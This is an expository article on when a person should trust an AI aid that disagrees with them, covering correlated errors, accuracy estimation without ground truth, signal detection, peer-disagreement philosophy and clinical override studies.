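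Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet listed up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short argument for each. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident of and left the others to the rater. The rows below the first two follow from the accuracies they report:

| | Humans alone, against Sonnet | With Sonnet's candidates | Humans alone, against Gemini | With Gemini's subtasks |
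|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans right when the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Humans right when the model was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Exactly one side right | 28% | 18% | 27% | 15% |
| Model wrong when exactly one side was right | 45% | 40% | 48% | 54% |
| φ | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

When people had AI help, their mistakes overlapped with the model's about as much as Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes overlapped with each other. Overall human accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and rising to 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks, so an organisation tracking only accuracy would not have noticed the overlap. On clearly described unsafe tasks for a household robot, raters working alone were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for those with help.

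This comparison is observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. They also scored raters against the answers the models gave separately, which were not always the ones the raters saw. On FACTS, for instance, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped the raters.

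Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern when they showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on items where the model was unsure. Raters improved by 17.4 percentage points on items the model had got right. They improved by 5.3 points on items it had got wrong, but that gain could be chance.

If people give way to the aid more often when they are wrong than when they are right, the aid is more likely to be wrong in the disagreements that remain. For example, if a person is right 80% of the time, an aid is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they disagree in 260 of 1,000 cases. The aid is wrong in 80 of those, or 31%. Suppose that after seeing the aid's answer, the person gives way in 70% of the 180 disagreements where the person is wrong and in 30% of the 80 where the person is right. That leaves 54 disagreements where the aid is right and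 56 where it is wrong, so the aid is wrong in 51% of the remaining disagreements.

The fact that the person holds out is now evidence that the aid is wrong. The person is 70% likely to hold out when right and 30% likely when wrong, so the odds that the aid is wrong rise by a factor of 70/30, from 4:9 to slightly better than even. If people held out equally often whether they were right or wrong, the factor would be 1 and the probability that the aid is wrong would stay at 31%. If they held out less often when they were right, that probability would fall.

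The table shows shifts in both directions. With Sonnet's candidates, the share of items on which only the humans were right fell by 44%, and the share on which only Sonnet was right fell by 31%, so Sonnet was wrong less often in the disagreements that remained. With Gemini's subtasks, the corresponding shares fell by 40% and 51%, so Gemini was wrong more often in those disagreements.

Even when a person gives way selectively enough to improve their accuracy, doing so hides some of the aid's mistakes. In the example, the person's final accuracy rises to 90.2%, but the number of cases on which both are wrong rises from 20 to 44, because the person drops 24 correct objections. Anyone using the formula therefore needs to either record the person's answer before showing the aid's or measure the person's accuracy after they have seen it. Using the unaided accuracy of 80% for disagreements that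 remain after the person sees the aid's answer would give a 31% chance that the person is right, when the true figure is 51%.

### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the truth

Checking answers takes a lot of work, and statisticians have long tried to grade judges from their answers alone. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, traces machine-learning researchers' interest in this problem to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, who wanted to rate doctors who reviewed the same patient files. Hui and Walter's method for medical tests, from the same period, also relies on conditional independence.

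Three judges are enough if their mistakes are independent and each is equally accurate on cases with and without the condition. For each pair of judges, take the share of cases on which they agree, double it and subtract one. The result equals the product of the two judges' scores, where a judge's score is 2p − 1 and p is their accuracy. Suppose a person, an aid and a second person agree as follows:

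- The first person and the aid agree on 74% of cases, which gives 0.48.
- The two people agree on 62%, which gives 0.24.
- The second person and the aid agree on 66%, which gives 0.32.

Multiplying 0.48 by 0.24 and dividing by 0.32 gives 0.36, the square of the first person's score. Their score is 0.6, so their accuracy is 80%. The same steps give 90% for the aid and 70% for the second person. This calculation doesn't require knowing any of the true answers. But one must also assume that the judges are better than chance, because judges who were right 20%, 10% and 30% of the time would agree with each other just as often.

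Corrada-Emmanuel objects to a version of this method by Platanios and colleagues because two judges' mistakes can be correlated overall even if their answers are independent among cases with the same true answer. Suppose half the cases have the condition, neither judge ever raises a false alarm, and one finds 60% of the true cases and the other 80%. Their accuracies are 80% and 90%, but all their mistakes are misses, so both are wrong on 4% of cases, rather than the 2% expected if their mistakes were independent. Corrada-Emmanuel therefore treats cases with and without the condition separately.

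He also proposes a check on the independence assumption. Every true error rate on a finite set of cases is a fraction of two whole numbers, so if the equations give an irrational number, the independence assumption must be false for that set. The test is very strict in practice, because even independent judges will rarely have exactly uncorrelated mistakes in a particular sample.

Without assumptions, the answers alone only partly narrow down how accurate a judge is. For one judge and 1,000 yes/no cases, Corrada-Emmanuel counts 167,668,501 possible combinations of how many cases have the condition, how many of those the judge got right, and how many of the others the judge got right. Knowing how many times the judge said yes reduces the number to about a quarter of a million.

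Correlated mistakes between AI systems are a serious problem for methods of this kind. Suppose an organisation has one person who is right 80% of the time and two aids that are each right 90% of the time. The person's mistakes are independent of the aids', but the aids' mistakes are correlated, with a φ of 0.60, like Sonnet's and Gemini's. The two aids agree on 93% of cases. The three-judge method treats that agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it estimates that each aid is right 96% of the time and the person 76%. With those estimates, the formula gives an 11% chance that an aid is wrong when the person contradicts it, but the true figure is 31%.

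## What if there are many possible answers, or either side is unsure?

When a person and an AI aid disagree on a yes/no question, one of them must be right, but a doctor and an AI program choosing among four diagnoses can disagree and both be wrong. People and AI systems are also often unsure, and how sure each was on a particular case can greatly change the odds that each is right.

### More than two answers

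Suppose the person is right on 80% of cases and the aid on 90%, their mistakes are independent, and every case has four possible answers. Suppose also that each, when wrong, is equally likely to give any of the three wrong answers. Of 3,000 cases, both are right in 2,160, only the person in 240, only the aid in 540, and neither in 60. When neither is right, they choose the same wrong answer a third of the time, so they agree in 20 of those 60 cases and disagree in 40.

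That makes 820 disagreements (240 plus 540 plus 40). The aid is wrong in 280 of them, or 34.1%, compared with 30.8% on a yes/no question. Both are wrong in 40, or 4.9%, so the person's chance of being right falls from 30.8% to 29.3% even though the aid is wrong more often. The odds that the person is right rather than the aid are still 4 to 9.

For other cases one needs q, the chance that the two give the same answer when both are wrong:

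P(aid wrong | disagreement) = (1 − p_A)[1 − q(1 − p_H)] / [1 − p_H p_A − q(1 − p_H)(1 − p_A)]

On a yes/no question, q is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If there are K options and wrong answers spread evenly over the incorrect ones, q is 1/(K − 1).

| Possible answers | They disagree in | Aid wrong when they disagree | Both wrong when they disagree | Shared answer wrong when they agree |
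|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 30.8% | 0% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 27.3% | 34.1% | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 27.8% | 35.2% | 6.4% | 0.3% |

When a person and an aid disagree on a harder question, the most likely explanation can be that both are wrong. If each is right 40% of the time on questions with ten options, they disagree in 80% of cases. Each is right in 30% of those disagreements, and both are wrong in the other 40%.

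Correlated mistakes can also have the opposite effect when there are more than two possible answers. On a yes/no question, an error covariance of 0.04 lowers the aid's chance of being wrong in a disagreement from 30.8% to 22.2%. With four options and evenly spread wrong answers, the same covariance raises that chance from 34.1% to 36.4%, because when both are wrong, they usually choose different wrong answers and so disagree. The person is right in only 18.2% of these disagreements, and both are wrong in another 18.2%.

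### Why agreement means more when wrong answers vary

If the person and the aid give the same answer to a four-option question, the odds that it is right are 4 × 9 × 3, or 108 to 1, compared with 36 to 1 on a yes/no question. The extra factor of 3 arises because two wrong answers match only one time in three. In the ten-option example, two parties who are each right only 40% of the time are right 80% of the time when they agree. Laplace's point about two witnesses who name the same ticket from a large urn rests on the same arithmetic.

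The bonus shrinks if the person and the aid tend to pick the same wrong answer. Suppose that, when wrong, each has an 80% chance of picking one particular option, the same for both, and a 10% chance of picking each of the other two. Then q is 0.66, and a shared answer is wrong in 1.8% of cases, twice the share for evenly spread errors. If both always picked the same option when wrong, the figure would return to 2.7%, however many options were on the list. If they had different favourite wrong answers, with the same percentages, q would fall to 0.17 and a shared answer would be wrong only 0.5% of the time.

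The number of options is therefore a poor guide to how much agreement is worth. When the language models that took the Colombian law test erred, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so for them a multiple-choice question worked almost like a yes/no question. Estimating q requires a sample of checked cases in which both parties were wrong, with a record of the wrong answer each gave.

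### Using which answer the person gave

Some mistakes are much more common than others. People looking at a blurred photograph may take a bear for a dog, but hardly ever for a truck. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) uses this fact to combine one person's answer with an AI model's probabilities.

The method needs a confusion matrix for the person, which is a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true answer. It also needs calibrated probabilities from the model, which means that answers to which the model assigns 80% turn out right about 80% of the time. If the person answers i, the probability that the truth is j is

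m_j × r(i | j) / (the sum of m_k × r(i | k) over every possible answer k)

where m_j is the model's calibrated probability for answer j, and r(i | j) is the share of true j cases that the person labels i. This is Bayes' rule, with the model's probabilities as the prior and the person's answer as the evidence.

In an example from Kerrigan and colleagues, a person labelled a photograph of a bear as a dog. VGG-19, an image-recognition network, gave "bear" a probability of 0.86. Such networks tend to be overconfident, and calibration reduced this to 0.78. Using the formula to combine this with the person's answer still gave "bear" a probability of 0.74.

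Invented figures for the remaining quantities show how a contradiction can matter so little. Suppose the model gives 0.78 to "bear" and 0.02 to "dog", and spreads the other 0.20 over fourteen further categories. Suppose also that the person says "dog" for 90% of dogs, 7% of bears and 1% of everything else. If the person says "dog", multiplying the model's probabilities by these rates gives 0.0546 for a bear, 0.018 for a dog and 0.002 for the rest combined, so the probability is 73% for a bear and 24% for a dog. Now suppose the person says "truck" instead, and the model gives "truck" the same 0.02. If the person says "truck" for 90% of trucks, 0.1% of bears and 0.2% of everything else, the probability of a truck is 94%. The results differ because this person mistakes a bear for a dog far more often than for a truck.

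Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of photographs labeled by online workers. In one, with ten categories, the person was wrong on 4.62% of images, the model on 6.10% and the combination on 2.85%. In the other, with 16 categories and deliberately distorted pictures, the error rates were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%. The "person's" answer for each image was a random worker's label, so the confusion matrix described a typical worker rather than a specific person.

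A full matrix for 16 categories contains 240 separate numbers, and some of the confusions are very rare, so estimating it directly could take thousands of checked cases. Kerrigan and colleagues instead start from a rough guess that the person is about as accurate as the model was in training and makes every kind of error equally often, then adjust that guess using checked cases. Ten checked cases were enough for the combination to outperform both the person and the model. A version that used only the model's answers, without its probabilities, never learned a useful combination on the ten-category images and needed many checked cases on the others.

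### How sure was the aid?

The aid's probabilities matter because they split disagreements into groups with very different chances that the aid is wrong. Suppose an aid is right on 90% of cases overall. It gives its answer a calibrated probability of 96% in three-quarters of cases and 72% in the rest. The person is right 80% of the time in both groups, and the question has two possible answers. The aid is then wrong in 14% of disagreements when it gives 96%, and in 61% when it gives 72%. Across all disagreements, it is wrong in 30.8%, the same figure as before.

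With two possible answers, the rule is to follow the person when their odds of being right exceed the odds the aid gives its own answer. Someone who is right 80% of the time should be followed whenever the aid's calibrated confidence is below 80%. In the example, this rule gives the right answer in 92% of cases, two percentage points more than the aid alone.

The person's confidence matters in the same way. Suppose the person who is right 80% of the time is sure in half the cases, with 95% accuracy when sure and 65% when unsure, and the aid gives only its answer. When the two disagree, the aid is wrong 68% of the time if the person was sure and 17% of the time if the person was unsure.

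All of this depends on calibration. Kerrigan and colleagues changed one model's confidence without changing its answers. Overconfidence moved the error rate of the person and model combined towards the model's own, while underconfidence moved it towards the person's. Correcting the confidence takes little data. For the worst-calibrated network in their tests, ten labelled images cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 5.2 to 3.0 points, and 5,000 images brought no further improvement.

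Trusting the person when the aid is unsure also helps only if the case isn't equally hard for the person. If the person in the example is right 83% of the time where the aid is confident and 70% where it is not, their overall accuracy is still 80%. But the aid is now wrong in only 48% of the disagreements where it is unsure, so it becomes the slightly better bet there too, and the two-point gain disappears.

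### Models with hidden scores

Kerrigan and colleagues assumed independence and found only weak dependence in their two sets of images. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a model that estimates the dependence instead. In this model, the person and the AI each have a hidden score for every possible answer, and the score for the true answer tends to be higher. A single number, ρ, measures how strongly the person's and the AI's scores rise and fall together beyond what the truth explains. The AI's scores can be worked out almost directly from its probabilities, but the person's scores have to be inferred from the label they choose and their rating of low, medium or high confidence.

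They fitted the model to the output of five image-recognition networks and to 28,997 classifications by 145 people, who sorted 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The hidden correlation ρ was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. On a yes/no question, if the person is right 80% of the time and the aid 90%, a ρ of 0.4 produces an error correlation φ of only about 0.2, which helps explain why Kerrigan and colleagues found the dependence weak.

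Steyvers and colleagues also measured how much each kind of information improved accuracy. On the most distorted images, combining only the two labels gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the person's confidence rating raised this to 68.6%, and adding the network's probabilities instead raised it to 70.7%. With both, plus a correction for the confusions typical of each party, accuracy reached 74.8%. Asking people how sure they are takes little effort, and it improved the combination about as much as modelling their typical confusions did.

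A simpler model can be more accurate. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced the hidden scores with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that here gives each party's answer a weight and multiplies that weight by the party's confidence. It ran in seconds and was more accurate than Steyvers and colleagues' model on the same kind of photographs. They also tested it on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts, where people and three Llama 2 language models had to tell the original from a version with altered results. Adding a person improved every team of language models, although the models alone were slightly more accurate than the people. When the regression ignored confidence, adding a person no longer reliably helped. On the photographs, ignoring confidence made no difference to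 pairs of a person and a network, because the networks gave nearly all their answers very high probabilities. Yáñez and colleagues chose language models that were not the best available, since a far stronger one might leave people with nothing to add.

When several experts are available, one can choose which to consult about a disagreement. The method of Kelly and colleagues, which also uses hidden scores, picks the expert whose vote should most reduce the uncertainty about what the majority would say. On chest X-rays with five radiologists, it needed 2.55 votes per image on average to predict the majority without error, while the closest rival method needed 3.16. There are many quantities to estimate because any two hidden scores can vary together, across answers as well as across judges. For three pathologists and one program choosing among four diagnoses, there are 78 variances and covariances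 to estimate, and with 16 possible answers there would be 1,830.

### A different cut-off after each verdict

Researchers who study alarms usually describe uncertainty with signal detection theory. In this theory, a person judging a case forms an impression, x, of how strongly the evidence points to the condition, and reports the condition if x is above some cut-off. The values of x follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −d′/2 for cases without the condition and +d′/2 for cases with it. The distance between the two centres, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well the person can tell the cases apart. Moving the cut-off trades misses against false alarms without changing d′. With the cut-off at zero, 80% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of 1.68 and 90% to a d′ of 2.56.

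When an aid gives its verdict first, the person should move the cut-off. That is the idea of Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model of 1985, which Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe as the usual account of how people work with yes/no aids. The best cut-offs follow from Bayes' rule in three steps:

- Let p be the probability of the condition given the aid's verdict, so the odds before the person looks are p to 1 − p.
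- An impression of strength x multiplies the odds by e^(d′x), the ratio of the heights of the two normal curves at x.
- If misses and false alarms are equally costly, the person should report the condition when the resulting odds are better than even, which happens when x is above c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′.

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), uses the same formula to calculate the best performance a person and an aid can reach together. For the 80% person and a 90% aid, with the condition present in half of all cases, p is 0.9 after an alarm and 0.1 after an all-clear, so the cut-off should be −1.31 after an alarm and +1.31 after an all-clear. The person then contradicts the aid in 32% of the cases where it is wrong and 1.6% of the cases where it is right. In 1,000 cases, the person overrides the aid about 46 times, and the aid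 is wrong in 32 of those cases, or 69%.

When the same two parties answered separately, the aid was wrong in only 31% of their disagreements. Someone who has already given the aid's verdict the right weight objects only when their own evidence is strong, so their objection should usually prevail. Bartlett and McCarley note that people in experiments tend to move the cut-off in the right direction but not far enough.

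Both cut-offs are higher when the condition is rare. If the base rate is 1%, an alarm from the same aid leaves only an 8.3% chance of the condition. The cut-off is then 1.42 after an alarm and 4.04 after an all-clear, and the person's evidence will almost never reach 4.04. A person who used the 1.42 cut-off would dismiss 72% of the correct alarms, which is the best policy only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad, dividing (1 − p)/p by 50 before taking the logarithm lowers the cut-off after an alarm to −0.90.

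How much does the best use of a yes/no aid gain? These are the accuracies for the same pair at a 50% base rate, under rules that Bartlett and McCarley compare:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin when the two disagree | 85% |
| Always follow the aid, the better party | 90% |
| Use the best cut-off after each verdict | 91.8% |
| Combine the aid's evidence with the person's, each weighted by its d′ | 93.7% |

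The best cut-offs add less than two points to what the aid achieves alone. Meyer (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, concludes that, in general, a person and a yes/no aid together often do little better than the better of the two could alone. In this example, half of the possible gain is out of reach because the aid gives only a yes or no, without the strength of its evidence.

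Designers can also set the aid's cut-off badly for the pair. Sorkin and Woods showed that the setting that gives an automated monitor its best detection and false alarm rates is generally not the one that makes the monitor and its operator perform best together. Suppose a person and an aid both have a d′ of 2, half the cases have the condition, and the person has time to look only at cases that the aid flags. With the aid's cut-off at zero, the aid alone is right 84.1% of the time and the pair 87.2%. Lowering the cut-off to −0.6 reduces the aid's accuracy to 80.0% but raises the pair's to 88.8%, because the person can reject many of the extra false alarms. The person also has to check 64% of cases instead of 50%, which is why Sorkin and Woods say the designer should take the operator's workload into account.

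### Combining evidence when it is correlated

Sorkin and Woods treat the person and the aid as partly correlated noisy channels. If a shadow on a scan makes a healthy patient look ill, it may raise both parties' evidence at once. Let ρ be the correlation between the two impressions among cases with the same true answer. If the two pool their evidence perfectly, the combined d′ is given by

d′² = (d′₁² + d′₂² − 2ρd′₁d′₂) / (1 − ρ²)

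Steyvers and colleagues derive the same expression for their hidden scores, and it determines the pair's accuracy even with 16 possible answers. *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection* (Sorkin and Dai, 1993) covers larger groups, whose best performance depends on how many members there are, how correlated their observations are and how their abilities differ.

For two equally good parties, the formula simplifies to 2d′₁²/(1 + ρ), so more correlation always lowers their combined accuracy. A person with a d′ of 2 is right 84.1% of the time alone. Adding a second person with the same d′ and a ρ of 0.7 would raise accuracy to 86.1%, while adding an equally good AI with a ρ of 0.4 would raise it to 88.4%. This is why Steyvers and colleagues advise that an aid should be as independent as possible of the people it advises.

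With unequal parties the pattern changes. Let the stronger have a d′ of 2 and the weaker a d′ of 1:

| ρ | Combined d′ | Accuracy | Best weight on the weaker party, relative to the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 86.8% | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.07 | 84.9% | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 84.1% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2.14 | 85.7% | −0.40 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 91.3% | −0.73 |

At ρ = 0.5 the weaker party adds nothing. Rewriting the formula shows why:

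d′² = d′₁² + (d′₂ − ρd′₁)² / (1 − ρ²)

The condition raises the stronger party's evidence by 2 on average. With a correlation of 0.5, that predicts a rise of 1 in the weaker party's evidence. The weaker party's evidence does rise by exactly 1, so it adds no information beyond what the stronger party's evidence already provides. In general, the weaker party's evidence adds nothing when ρ equals d′₂/d′₁, the ratio of the weaker party's ability to the stronger's. Steyvers and colleagues find the same turning point.

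Above that point, the weaker party's evidence is mostly noise that the stronger party shares. If the weaker party's evidence is unusually high, the shared noise is probably raising the stronger party's evidence too, so the best weight on the weaker party's evidence is negative, which subtracts some of that noise. Noise-cancelling headphones use the same principle, with a microphone that records the noise so that the electronics can remove it. The same thing happens with yes/no answers when a trainee makes all of the specialist's mistakes and others besides, because the trainee's disagreement is then a reason to trust the specialist more.

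Exploiting a high correlation requires knowing the strength of both parties' evidence on every case and having a good estimate of ρ. Someone who believed that ρ was 0.9 when it was 0.5 would subtract far too much, and the pair's accuracy would fall to 76.1%, eight points below that of the stronger party alone. Ignoring the correlation does less harm. With the weights that are best for independent evidence and a true ρ of 0.5, accuracy would be 82.8%, still slightly below that of the stronger party alone.

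## Should the person's reasons in the case at hand outweigh the track records?

A doctor who contradicts an aid usually has a reason specific to the patient, such as a shadow that looks like an old scar. The calculation so far has used how often she is right and how sure she feels, but not that reason. Whether to include it depends partly on whether the aid had the same information.

Often the aid didn't have all the information the person had. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines a trusted weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that you have been seeding the clouds. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore her. An aid that reads only today's scan is in the forecaster's position if the doctor knows the patient had an operation last month. Philosophers mostly argue about the harder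 case of epistemic peers, who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it, but still disagree.

### The case for going by the record

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes friends splitting a restaurant bill. He works out in his head that each person owes $43, and a friend gets $45. The two have done such sums many times, and when they disagree, she is right as often as he is. Neither is tired, and neither has had more wine than the other. Christensen thinks he should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

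Elga argues that when someone disagrees with you, you should give yourself the same chance of being right as you would have given before thinking about the question, supposing that the two of you were going to disagree in these circumstances. He calls this the equal weight view, although it also covers people of unequal ability. The earlier formulas, which calculate this chance from the two track records, are one way to follow his rule.

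Elga argues that any other policy would let people conclude, without evidence, that they are the better judge. Suppose a radiologist and a program are equally accurate, but in every disagreement she thinks she is 70% likely to be right. After 100 disagreements, she will believe she was right in about 70 and is therefore the better judge, although nobody has checked any of the cases. If the two disagree on 18% of cases, she will think she is about seven percentage points more accurate than the program.

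The person might object that she can follow her own reasoning and see that it is sound. Christensen replies that people know in advance that they will find their own reasons convincing whenever they disagree with someone, so having such reasons doesn't show who made the mistake. He compares this to wearing one of two watches of the same make, with equally good records, that show 4:10 and 4:20, where wearing one is no reason to trust it more.

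The rule still allows some features of the case to count. Elga imagines a friend who can't think straight in hot weather. If you believed beforehand that she would be the one in error in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements, you should be 80% confident that she is wrong when one occurs. Christensen considers a friend who says that each share of the bill is $450, more than the whole table owes. He thinks he can dismiss that answer because he not only feels certain but has also compared it with the total, a kind of check that rarely goes wrong, and his friend probably hasn't.

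### The case for counting the evidence itself

Thomas Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ends up ignoring the evidence the two parties were judging. Suppose one peer gives a hypothesis a probability of 20%, which is what the evidence supports, and the other misreads the same evidence and says 80%. The equal weight view requires both to move to 50%, so the one who read the evidence correctly has to change as much as the one who didn't. In another of Kelly's examples, the evidence supports 30%, but one peer says 70% and the other 90%. On the equal weight view, it is reasonable for them to settle on 80%, even though both misread the evidence.

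On Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, the original evidence and the two opinions all count, and how much each counts varies from case to case. He thinks even someone who is right should take disagreement into account. He imagines a mathematician whose valid proof is independently judged unsound by all her colleagues. She should become less confident, because she can't be certain that the mistake is theirs. As more peers give their opinions, those opinions count for more and the original evidence for less, so with a large enough group the two views lead to nearly the same conclusion.

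Suppose that in one case the evidence really favours the person's answer by 50 to 1, and that the aid, which is right 90% of the time, says the opposite. If the two sources are independent, the chance that the aid is wrong is 85% (odds of 50 to 9). But suppose the person is right in only 95% of the cases where the evidence looks that strong to them. Their judgment then favours their answer by only 19 to 1, and the chance that the aid is wrong falls to 68%. Kelly's view lets a person who has judged the evidence correctly come closer to 85%, while on Elga's and Christensen's view the person should use 68%.

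The first figure is hard to rely on because someone who has misread the evidence will also think that it favours them by 50 to 1. Kelly accepts that good and bad reasoning can feel the same from the inside, but he denies that they are therefore equally justified. He may be right about justification, but someone trying to work out which party is probably wrong can't use a rule that requires knowing who read the evidence correctly, so the record of similar judgements is the better guide. Kelly's objection has more force if a third person can check the reason, for example by looking up whether the patient had the operation. The result of that check is new evidence and should be weighted by its strength.

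The philosophical dispute is still open. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* defends a position close to Elga's against Kelly. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, show that several obvious ways of stating equal weight in terms of probabilities don't work. According to *More Hope for Conciliationism*, both changing one's mind and standing firm seem to ignore part of the evidence.

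### Putting a reason into the calculation

Campagner and colleagues use "broken leg" for the relatively uncommon cases in which a person correctly spots an algorithm's mistake. The term comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In the usual telling, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg.

A person's reason for disagreeing with the aid has a likelihood ratio, like any other evidence. Suppose the aid is wrong in 10% of cases, and a certain kind of reason turns up in 50% of the cases where the aid is wrong and 1% of the cases where it is right, for a likelihood ratio of 50. In 1,000 cases, the reason appears in 50 of the 100 where the aid is wrong and 9 of the 900 where it is right. So when the person has such a reason, the aid is wrong in 50 of 59 cases, or about 85%.

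The result depends heavily on the 1%. The next table keeps the 50% fixed and varies how often people find a "special reason" when the aid is right. The last column shows how often the final decision is right if the person overrides the aid whenever they find such a reason and follows it otherwise.

| Reason found when the aid is right | Cases with a reason, per 1,000 | Aid wrong when there is a reason | Final decisions right |
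|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59 | 85% | 94.1% |
| 5% | 95 | 53% | 90.5% |
| 10% | 140 | 36% | 86% |
| 20% | 230 | 22% | 77% |
| 50% | 500 | 10% | 50% |

The aid alone is right 90% of the time. If people catch half of its mistakes, overriding it stops being worthwhile once they also find reasons to override it in more than about 5.6% of the cases where it is right. The threshold is this low because the aid is right nine times as often as it is wrong, so people have nine times as many chances to find a misleading reason as a good one.

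A reason and the disagreement it causes should not be counted as separate evidence. Suppose the person is right 80% of the time, independently of the aid, so that the aid is wrong in 80 of their 260 disagreements per 1,000 cases. Those odds are 4 to 9, and multiplying them by 50, because a special reason is 50 times as likely when the aid is wrong, would give a 96% chance that the aid is wrong. But if a special reason always leads to a disagreement, the 59 cases with a reason are already among the 260. The aid is wrong in 50 of those 59 (85%, as before) and in only 30 of the other 201 (15%). So if the person disagrees without a special reason, the aid is more likely to be right than the overall record of disagreements suggests.

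To find out how good people's special reasons are, an organisation has to record each reason before anyone knows the true answer, including those that turn out to be misleading. This takes many cases. With the figures in the first row, 200 checked cases would contain about 12 special reasons, of which about two would be misleading, too few to tell a 1% rate from a 3% one.

### Why confidence alone doesn't guarantee a gain

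If the person and the aid both say how sure they are, it seems natural to follow whichever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this can make decisions worse than either party's alone, even if both sets of probabilities are calibrated. An invented example with 150 cases shows how:

| Person's probability of the condition | Aid's probability of the condition | Cases | Condition |
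|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 30 | present in all |
| 30% | 60% | 30 | present in all |
| 60% | 60% | 20 | absent in all |
| 30% | 30% | 70 | absent in all |

Both parties are calibrated. The person gives the condition a 60% probability in 50 cases, 30 of which have it, and a 30% probability in 100 cases, 30 of which have it. The same is true of the aid. Each is right in 100 of the 150 cases, or 67%. But whenever the two disagree, the more confident one says no and the condition is present. Following the more confident party or averaging the two probabilities therefore gives the right answer in only 70 cases, or 47%.

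The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. To be at least as accurate as the less accurate party in every situation, a rule must always follow the same party, except when the other gives exactly 0% or 100%, because nothing anyone else says can change a calibrated certainty. A probability of 95% isn't enough, since it may be far off in the cases where the two disagree. In the example, when the person says 60%, the actual probability is 100% if the aid says 30%, and 0% if the aid says 60%.

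The theorem applies even if both parties give a well-calibrated probability for every case. This makes it stronger than the limit Campagner and colleagues describe, which covers rules that use only the two overall accuracies.

The theorem doesn't show that combining answers usually fails. The example is contrived, and the theorem is about what one can guarantee without knowing how the two parties' answers are related. Peng and colleagues point to two things that make gains possible, independent mistakes and data on how both parties did on the same cases. In the example, anyone who checked past cases would have noticed that the condition is present exactly when the two disagree, and would have been right every time. The theorem also covers only yes/no decisions scored by the number of mistakes. When probabilities are scored by squared error, averaging the two parties' probabilities is never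 worse than relying on the worse party.

Peng and colleagues suggest that one party make the decisions and the other override only obvious mistakes. The broken-leg rule in the first row of the earlier table is similar. A special reason in that row is right 85% of the time. The rule works only because the 1% and 50% figures come from a record of both parties on the same cases.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who knows their own record and how often the AI's predictions resemble theirs, but is unsure how well the AI's predictions track the truth. If the person's and the AI's errors are negatively correlated and the AI is known to be at least somewhat informative, the person can make a small adjustment to their prediction and be sure of improving it on average. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed improvement requires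 a more accurate AI, a less accurate person, or both. Byun and Wilder compared people's predictions with those of language models on forecasting and social-science questions and found positively correlated errors. Asking a model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

### When a pair does better than both of its members

Suppose the final decision always matches the answer that the person and the aid gave when they agreed. It can then differ from the aid's answer only when the person overrides the aid, and from the person's own answer only when the person gives way. Each override either corrects a mistake by the aid or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Campagner and colleagues show that the pair is therefore more accurate than both of its members exactly when two conditions hold:

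- The aid is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrides it.
- The person's first answer is wrong in more than half of the cases where they give way.

If the aid is more accurate than the person, the first condition is enough, because it ensures that the second holds too. If the person is more accurate, the second is enough.

Their seven clinical studies show how often clinicians met these conditions. The percentages below come from their counts:

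| Study | Person alone | Aid alone | Final decision | Aid wrong when the person overrode it | Person wrong when they gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% | 69% |
| Heartbeat recordings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% | 83% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% | 75% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% | 88% |
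| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% | 55% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% | 60% |

In the last three studies, the clinicians' final decisions were more accurate than both their first answers and the aid's answers. In the other four, the clinicians improved on their first answers but would have done better to follow the aid every time.

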